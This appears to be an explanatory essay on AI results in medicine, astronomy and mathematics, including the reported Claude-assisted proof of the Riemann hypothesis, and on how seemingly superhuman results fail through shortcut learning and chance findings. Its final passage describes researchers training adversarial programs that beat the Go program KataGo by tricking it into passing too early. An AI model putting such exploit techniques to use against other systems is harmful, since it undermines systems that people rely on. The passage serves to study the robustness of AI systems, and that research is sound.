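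Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a system called SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from roughly 65,000 people. It first learned, without diagnoses, to match the signals that different sensors recorded during the same stretch of sleep. The researchers then used health records from Stanford to train it to predict diseases diagnosed more than a week after a patient's night in the clinic.

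They tested the model's predictions for 1,041 conditions on 5,019 other patients and scored them mainly with the C-index. This is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who became ill sooner. It resembles the AUC but takes into account when people fall ill. The C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 of the conditions, including 0.89 for Parkinson's disease, 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.80 for heart failure.

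Thapa and colleagues did not compare SleepFM with doctors. They mainly compared it with a model given only age, sex, body-mass index and race or ethnicity, which also did well, reaching 0.79 for death. The sleep recordings added most for neurological diseases, where the average AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.72. For cancers it rose only from 0.73 to 0.76, and SleepFM without age and sex as inputs did no better than the simple model. SleepFM's AUC was 0.90 for both breast and prostate cancer, but men rarely get breast cancer and women cannot get prostate cancer. If the test included patients of both sexes, a model given only age and sex would already rank many of them correctly.

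On a separate group, the Sleep Heart Health Study, SleepFM had an AUC of 0.82 for stroke and 0.88 for death from cardiovascular disease. The first stage of training did not include this group, but the researchers then adjusted the model on 3,291 of its participants before testing it on 2,000 others. This shows that a hospital could adapt the system with its own labelled data, but not that the system would work there unchanged. The researchers also tested it on Stanford patients from 2020 onwards, a period after the training data ended. The AUC for dementia was 0.83 for these patients, compared with 0.87 for the earlier ones. Most people in the data had gone to a clinic because of a suspected sleep disorder or another medical problem, so the results may not hold for people who sleep well.

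### Pancreatic cancer before diagnosis

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed an AI model called REDMOD to look for early signs in the texture of the pancreas on CT scans. Mayo Clinic says radiologists had originally read all the scans as normal, including those of patients who later turned out to have cancer. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the researchers trained REDMOD on 969 patients and tested it on 493 others, 63 of whom were later diagnosed with cancer.

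REDMOD flagged 73% of the 63 cancers, while two abdominal radiologists who reread the scans caught 38.9% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The median scan was taken 475 days before diagnosis. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%. With only 63 cancers, the 73% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but the gap between REDMOD and the radiologists is larger than that. Both radiologists had three years of experience after residency, so the result does not establish that REDMOD outperforms the best specialists.

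The radiologists' 38.9% suggests that these early cancers are at least partly visible to specialists. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* describes reviews of old scans in which radiologists found irregular tissue and a loss of the normal fatty pattern up to 34 months before diagnosis. *Improved Pancreatic Cancer Detection and Localization on CT Scans* reports that signs are often visible 6 to 18 months before diagnosis. Reviewers who know that a patient developed cancer look harder and know where to look, so these reviews exaggerate what a radiologist could have noticed at the time. Still, specialists can see some of these signs when they look for them, and REDMOD may be partly using the same ones.

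Other models detect tumours that are already present, which radiologists do routinely but imperfectly. *Improved Pancreatic Cancer Detection and Localization on CT Scans* reports that radiologists detect 58% to 77% of pancreatic tumours smaller than two centimetres. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2023 system that achieved an AUC above 0.98 for pancreatic lesions in more than 6,000 patients from several centres. The system outperformed radiologists even when only they had scans with contrast dye, and its output improved their readings. It is therefore superhuman relative to those radiologists, but at a task they already know how to do.

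### Whether acting on the signals helps patients

A model can detect a disease accurately without helping patients. It helps only if doctors act on the result and patients do better than they would have otherwise. A randomised trial tests this most directly, because it assigns patients to the new method at random.

One such trial, ARISE, tested AI triage for heart attacks, which cardiologists can recognise on an ECG themselves. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, the system shortened the time from arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes, and the odds of death from cardiac causes were 27% lower. The trial took place at a single hospital in Taipei, but it shows that a system can help patients without finding anything specialists cannot see. Patients probably benefited because doctors could give an existing,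 effective treatment sooner.

Noseworthy and colleagues ran a prospective, non-randomised trial of the network that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation in normal-looking tracings. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that about 1,000 people at risk of stroke wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of those the network had classed as high-risk and 1.6% of those classed as low-risk. This is good evidence that the network's score helps identify people with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation.

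The trial also compared this screening with usual care. Over a median of about ten months, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk people who were screened and 3.6% of those under usual care. Much of this difference may come from the monitors, since anyone who wears one for weeks is more likely to get a diagnosis. The comparison also counted diagnoses rather than strokes, which finding atrial fibrillation is meant to prevent.

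EchoNext's developers ran it on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. According to Physics World, it classed 9% as high-risk, 55% of these patients later had a first echocardiogram, and almost three-quarters of those scans found disease, twice the usual rate. Medical Dialogues describes this as a silent deployment, so doctors ordered the scans for their own reasons, and the patients they chose were probably more likely to be ill than the 45% who had no scan. In a small prospective pilot, 73% of the high-risk participants had structural heart disease that nobody had recognised. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared EchoNext, as NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced in June. These results show that EchoNext finds undiagnosed disease, but they do not yet show that it helps patients live longer or better.

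Acting on an early warning of pancreatic cancer is harder because a radiologist may see no tumour to biopsy or remove. About one in eight people in REDMOD's test set later had cancer. That share is far smaller among people who have an abdominal scan for other reasons, so a larger share of REDMOD's alarms would be false in ordinary use. AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* says the findings still need prospective validation. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that the developers want to start with people at high risk, among whom a smaller share of the alarms would be false.

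## What has AI found in scientific archives and in mathematics?

In astronomy or mathematics, one new object or one correct proof is a discovery as soon as somebody has checked it, whereas a medical model has to improve patients' health, which takes years to establish. The AI system may contribute speed, breadth (covering more material than people could), or a new idea.

### A hundred million images

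The Hubble search by O'Ryan and Gómez shows the speed and breadth of AI. A person viewing one image a second would need 27,667 hours to view all 99.6 million, or about nine and a half years of eight-hour days without a day off. AnomalyMatch took 60 hours, and an expert then had to look at only the 5,000 top-ranked images.

To learn from unlabelled images, the software made two copies of each, one altered slightly and the other heavily. If it was confident in its answer for the slightly altered copy, it adjusted its parameters to give the same answer for the heavily altered one. This trains a network to ignore differences that don't matter. Because few of the labelled images contained anomalies, the software also showed those to the network more often than the other labelled images.

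O'Ryan and Gómez then mapped which pixels had raised an image's score. For a gravitational lens, they were in the arc of bent light, and for a merger, they were in the streams of stars that gravity had pulled out of the galaxies. One ordinary galaxy scored highly, apparently because a loose spiral arm looked like such a stream. An astronomer would look at the same features and might also mistake the arm for a stream.

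The search found 629 mergers, 417 of them absent from the scientific literature, and 140 candidate lenses, 86 of them new. O'Ryan could not classify another 43 objects. The search was originally meant to find more discs of dust and gas seen edge-on around young stars, but it found only two, and both were already known.

ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, over 800 of them undocumented. The researchers' own paper supports lower figures. It lists 1,339 objects, but 163 of them are ordinary galaxies, which leaves 1,176 anomalies. The paper also counts 810 of the 1,339 objects as unrecorded, but about 100 of those are ordinary galaxies. That leaves roughly 700 to 750 new anomalies, which is still a large number from an archive that astronomers have used for decades.

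AI systems have likewise found security flaws in old software that programmers had overlooked for years.

### Protein structures and an enzyme system

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, combines breadth with the ability to find a pattern that people cannot see. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can tell the shape by looking at the sequence of units. Biologists had long known that if two positions in the chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein. But they could not use such clues to predict accurate shapes for most proteins until AlphaFold did so in an international contest in 2020.

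Determining one protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published AlphaFold's structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number determined in laboratories. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists now routinely use the predictions as a starting point, but they still need experiments where a prediction has a low confidence score or where a protein changes shape as it works.

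In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model working on parts of one task) searched 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. They picked 3,500 candidates and cut these to 20 in about 21 hours, and a first laboratory test followed.

A person looking at one cluster a second, eight hours a day, would need about 180 years to see them all. The agents cannot have read the clusters one by one either, since each agent would have had to read about 26 a second. Conventional search software presumably did most of the early filtering, and the agents' judgement mattered more in narrowing 3,500 candidates to 20.

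Researchers in Copenhagen dispute how new the discovery was. The New York Times reported in September that a group there had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people already knew of the system, and Anthropic's search at most found it again. The group's findings may also have influenced the search, in which case Claude did not find the system independently. Settling this would take a record of what information the agents had, because the size of the search is not evidence either way and the laboratory test only examined what the enzyme does. Until then, the evidence that the search was fast and broad is much stronger than the evidence that it produced a new idea. It would take far more than one test to establish how the system works in living cells and whether it has any use.

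### Sweeping through open problems

Mathematics has its own archive of thousands of published but unsolved problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has pointed out that an AI system can try a thousand of them and solve the easy ones. A system that can solve only 1% of them would still produce about ten solutions. Someone who hears only about those ten cannot tell whether the system is good at hard problems or just able to try many quickly.

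In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results produced by an AI model. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts the number of results at 377, and The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the magazine Quanta reported that most of the results came from a single prompt. Many came with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Calculating the model's success rate would also require knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

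Some of these results may still contain real ideas. One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in 49 pages. A few weeks later, Superinteressante reports, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. A specialist can easily follow an argument that short, so people had apparently missed something they could have understood, much as astronomers had missed mergers they would have recognised.

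Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops the proof-checking language Lean, lists other results from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 246. Anthropic announced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had completed the original proof in the 1990s, and people had been translating it into Lean for years, so the gain was in saved labour.

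### The Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever.

The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". OpenAI is the paper's sole named author, but according to the paper, mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The society also stresses that the solution uses a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. The central plan therefore came largely from people, and the AI helped carry it out.

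On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The result attracted little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8% of those up to a million. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula overestimates this count by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to, which is 1,000 for a million.

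The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and look for its zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0. Some zeros lie at the negative even integers and are easy to find. Each of the others adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If the real part of the zero is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. Riemann conjectured that β is always 1/2. If even one zero had a real part of 3/4, the errors at x = 10²⁴ would be on the scale of 10¹⁸ instead of 10¹².

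Computers had already located trillions of nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all with real part 1/2, and most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis. They could already see the pattern but lacked a proof that it holds for all of the infinitely many zeros.

Press reports on Claude and the hypothesis seem to contradict each other because they describe two separate results. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound on a related question. Anthropic states that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis and that the bound was an unintended by-product of the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but described the bound as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the AI model as its author. It credits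 Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman with studying the result and taking responsibility for communicating it.

The second result is a proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. On 20 November he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

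### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. It starts from a running total over the primes:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, so only primes and their powers contribute. The constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the sum's expected average value, which leaves the irregular part of the primes' distribution.

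For y = 10, the numbers that contribute to the sum are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their contributions total 9.11, so G(10) = 9.11 − 23.03 + 15.77, or about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π (about 1.84). At y = 10, the difference is about 0.02, which is within the limit of about 0.15.

The first stage proves that, for certain combinations of such totals, the value at x never exceeds x^(1/2 + 9ε) in a window from Y to Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as one likes. Such a window might run from a million to a billion, and the proof gives windows as far along the number line as needed.

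The second stage assumes that some zero has a real part greater than 1/2. Its wave would grow faster than the upper limit, and because a wave swings both up and down, it would exceed that limit somewhere in a late enough window. So no such zero can exist. The proof doesn't need a matching lower limit.

The third stage uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. The zeros in question come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, which the second stage has excluded, so all of these zeros must lie on the line.

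Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the upper bound. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in a setting where mathematicians had already proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. His method limits how many points of some kind can exist by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes to order 50 at each point can have at most 20 such points, and a higher order of vanishing (multiplicity) at the same degree would tighten that limit.

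Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea of the new proof is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties can conflict. For example, any positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is at least 1,048,576, so if another argument shows that it is smaller than a million, at least one assumption must be false.

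To get enough divisibility, the proof uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift acts as one more order of vanishing. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. If X is a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts.

### The state of checking

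Independent groups checked the code within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the theorem is stated correctly and that its proof is correct. Checking how the theorem is stated matters because a formal proof can be correct and still prove something easier than its title suggests. The checkers confirmed that the theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib.

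Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function, but not for all the wider families that interest mathematicians.

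The argument is much less difficult than the 17 million lines suggest. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version with several programs and found no errors. Many outlets also repeated a mention in Alpöge's note of a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he said on 23 November that this had been a joke.

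People have been slower to understand the proof. The second version of Rubinstein's exposition ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz describes two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI helped write and no independent person has fully reviewed. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the proof's central mechanism. That month, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thinks no human yet fully understands the proof.

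The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, told the BBC that the institute drew up those rules before AI could do such work.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further relatives of the zeta function. An independent check found that the company's code compiles but assumes three outside theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the code states those theorems correctly, so this extension has much weaker support than Alpöge's original result.

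### Whose idea it was

The software checks establish that the proof is correct, but not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account. He works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason for some caution, though he has also been frank about what he did not understand.

According to Alpöge, he chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied technical steps beyond his knowledge of the subject, including the length of the chain. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so another AI system's work also contributed. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central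 role. Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new kind of idea. In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador argues in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He likens Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person can. He says he is not a mathematician and that he generated his map of the proof automatically, so the comparison is only suggestive.

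Tao's second possibility fits better. Rubinstein's exposition describes an unexpected connection from the distribution of primes to theta functions, elliptic curves and a special symmetry that some of these curves have. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few mathematicians, if any, know all of that well enough to use it. Breadth of knowledge seems to be what allowed Claude to continue where Alpöge could not, whereas the Hubble search had breadth of data. The link between these distant fields was also an idea that people had not had, so breadth and originality are hard to separate in this case.

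Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. His 940-page draft proof, which takes a completely different approach, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, thinks it is credible and has no major gaps. According to Torres, however, readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and Masullo says the draft isn't fit to submit. If he can repair it, people will have proved the same theorem without AI, but much more slowly.

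Tao's point about easy problems does not explain this result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, notes that earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to suit AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test in advance, so it could not have been picked out after a machine solved it. Experts did not expect a proof soon, either. Five weeks before the announcement Tao had suggested 2050, and one week before it forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) concludes that AI has overtaken humans in mathematics, but the evidence so far shows a specialist and an AI system succeeding together. Nobody has reported whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance.

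## How do apparently superhuman results fail?

An AI system can outscore specialists without having the ability that the score seems to measure. It may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature, such as which hospital took the image, that predicts the answer in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to the task. A search through thousands of candidate patterns will also turn up some that fit by luck. Even a system that outperforms every human at a task can make errors that a beginner would avoid.

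### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of knee disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Neither habit would plausibly show in a knee. The researchers concluded that the networks had found image features that happened to correlate with the habits, and did not attribute the scores to luck.

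One likely shortcut is to infer facts about patients from the clinic that took the image. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and that patients differed significantly between centres.

Suppose that clinic A has 100 patients, 40 of whom drink beer, and clinic B has 100 patients, 70 of whom do. A network that recognises only the clinic gives everyone at clinic B the same, higher score. Pairing each of the 110 drinkers with each of the 90 abstainers gives 9,900 pairs. In 4,200 of these (70 × 60), the drinker comes from B and the abstainer from A, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 4,500, both come from the same clinic and get the same score, which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900,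 or about 0.65, even though the network can't tell drinkers from abstainers within either clinic.

A network can learn to use the traces an X-ray machine leaves in its images, even without data on which clinic each image came from, because those traces can reduce its training error just as signs of disease can. If the test patients come from the same clinics, the traces work for them too, and the test score looks good.

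Hill and colleagues tried to remove two suspected cues, the site and the X-ray machine's manufacturer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that this was only marginally successful because the networks picked up other cues instead. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers note in their paper that a network's ability to detect such a variable doesn't prove that it uses the variable for another task, so exactly how the networks predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays remains unknown.

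### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had earlier measured how much a shortcut can raise a model's score on a real diagnostic task. They trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions.

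Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward, and its labels also counted cases where a radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia. Because of this gap, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image, and did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

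The pneumonia network did much worse when all the test patients came from one hospital, where recognising the hospital could not help. Its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 for NIH's, compared with 0.931 when the two groups were pooled. At Indiana University's hospital network, which had supplied no training data for pneumonia, it was 0.815. The network did about as well there as at Mount Sinai, so unfamiliar images were not the main reason for the fall from 0.931. The pooled score had overstated the network's ability, and scoring each hospital separately would have shown this without outside data.

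To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
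| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more that knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the networks scored on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, but their scores on X-rays from Indiana did not improve. The Indiana scores even seem to fall, though this is uncertain because only 39 X-rays there were labelled as pneumonia and each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09.

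Cropping the images would not have solved the problem. Radiographers place a metal marker in the frame to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals, but much of the rest of the image also identifies the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

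Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

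### How researchers expose a shortcut

In external validation, researchers fix a model's parameters before testing it on patients from other hospitals, because any adjustment could fit the model to a new hospital's quirks. They report results for each hospital separately, and they need enough patients with the disease to measure a drop in performance. The new hospital must also lack the link between cue and disease that existed in the training data. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for a prostate biopsy study, warns that validation data with the same link between scanner and diagnosis will give overly optimistic results.

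Some shortcuts work across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may detect the tubes instead, as Zech and colleagues point out. It would do well at almost any hospital but miss emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that shortcuts can also work on data from other sources, and concluded that external validation alone may not reveal a bad model.

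A biological link can mislead in the same way. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* describes a network that predicts mutations from images of tumour tissue. The network may partly be detecting microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that comes with many mutations and changes the tumour's appearance. Tumours from another hospital would show the same association, so good results there would not prove that the network detects any particular mutation.

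Researchers can also remove a suspected cue and see how far the score falls. A large fall suggests that the system relied on the cue, but a small one proves little because other cues may remain. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 networks still recognised the source of an image after researchers cropped it to the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, covering parts of the image produced strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. Maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction can also miss shortcuts, since a network may use the right region of an image but the wrong feature within it.

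Balancing the data makes a cue useless without removing it. If each scanner's images came equally from healthy and diseased patients, recognising the scanner would no longer help a network predict disease. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes a network for hip fractures whose performance collapsed when researchers balanced such factors. Researchers can balance only the factors that somebody has thought of and recorded.

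Prospective testing catches some of the remaining failures. Researchers freeze the model, run it on new patients as they arrive and record each prediction before anyone knows the outcome. In a silent trial, doctors don't see the predictions, so the model can't influence the diagnoses used to score it. The patients are also at the stage of illness where doctors would use the model, before a treatment such as a chest tube shows up in their images.

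Some models pass these tests. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes work by Campanella and colleagues, who trained a model on 8,461 slides of lung cancer to predict mutations in a gene called EGFR. The AUC was 0.847 at the original centre, 0.870 at outside centres and 0.890 in a prospective silent trial. If the model had relied on a shortcut peculiar to the original centre, the AUC would have fallen at the outside centres. The results don't rule out a shortcut that works at every centre, but that would matter less here because the model only has to indicate which patients need a rapid genetic test.

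Newer systems still learn shortcuts. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about photoacoustic imaging, which uses light to produce sound in tissue. Hospitals are beginning to base many diagnostic tools on large pre-trained models, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a shared model can spread to all the tools built on it. Researchers can look for shortcuts with *RoentMod*, which adds synthetic findings to an existing chest X-ray and preserves the rest of the scan. They can then check whether adding only signs of one condition changes a model's diagnosis of another.

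### Chance findings in large searches

The beer result would probably have held up on more X-rays from the same clinics, because the clinics really did differ. A chance finding disappears when researchers look at new data. The risk of chance findings grows with the size of the search, so it is greatest for systems whose main advantage is that they can search more than people can.

Suppose that researchers test 10,000 candidate patterns in medical records, and that 20 of them are real. They accept a pattern if it passes a statistical test with a threshold of 0.001, which means that a worthless pattern passes by luck once in a thousand times. A real pattern passes 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. On average, the search gives

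true findings = 20 × 0.80 = 16

false findings = 9,980 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Suppose 20 of 10,000 patterns are real, and a test with a threshold of 0.001 finds 16 of them. The test will also pass about 10 of the 9,980 worthless patterns, so about 10 of its 26 "discoveries", or 38%, are false. The threshold limits the share of worthless patterns that pass, not the share of discoveries that are wrong. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patterns were real, the same test would give 1,600 true findings and only 8 false ones.

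A stricter threshold reduces false findings but also causes the test to miss more real patterns. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.000005, and at most about one such search in twenty would produce any false finding. But with the same amount of data, the test would detect only about a third of the real patterns, instead of 80%.

Replication on fresh data is often a better solution. The researchers test the 26 patterns again in patients who played no part in the search. With only 26 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 is strict enough. If the power is again 80%, about 13 of the 16 real patterns pass, along with an average of 0.5 of the 10 false ones, so the share of false findings drops from 38% to about 4%. The surviving patterns will usually look weaker than before, because the first search was more likely to select patterns that looked stronger by chance.

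A model must be tested on fresh data. Suppose a laboratory builds 100 worthless models, unrelated to one another, and tests them all on the same 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. Their AUCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best will typically reach about 0.65. Someone who hears only about that model will think it can tell sick patients from healthy ones. Setting aside a test set prevents this only if the researchers don't use it to choose the best model.

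Training a neural network is also a kind of search, because it can draw on any feature of an image that reduces the error. Health Imaging quotes Hill and colleagues as saying that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing", so a new medical pattern needs much more proof than a correlation found by a network.

False findings do less harm when people can recognise them. O'Ryan could discard ordinary galaxies by looking at them. But if an AI system finds a sign of heart disease that people cannot see in retinal photographs, nobody can tell by looking whether the sign is false, so researchers have to test it on new data.

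### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Shortcuts and chance findings make a system look better than it is. A system's ability can also be real but incomplete, as in the game of Go. Two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by examining possible continuations, and how well it plays depends on the number of positions it examines, called visits.

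Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to evaluate any position, but could not read its parameters. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing its turn too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

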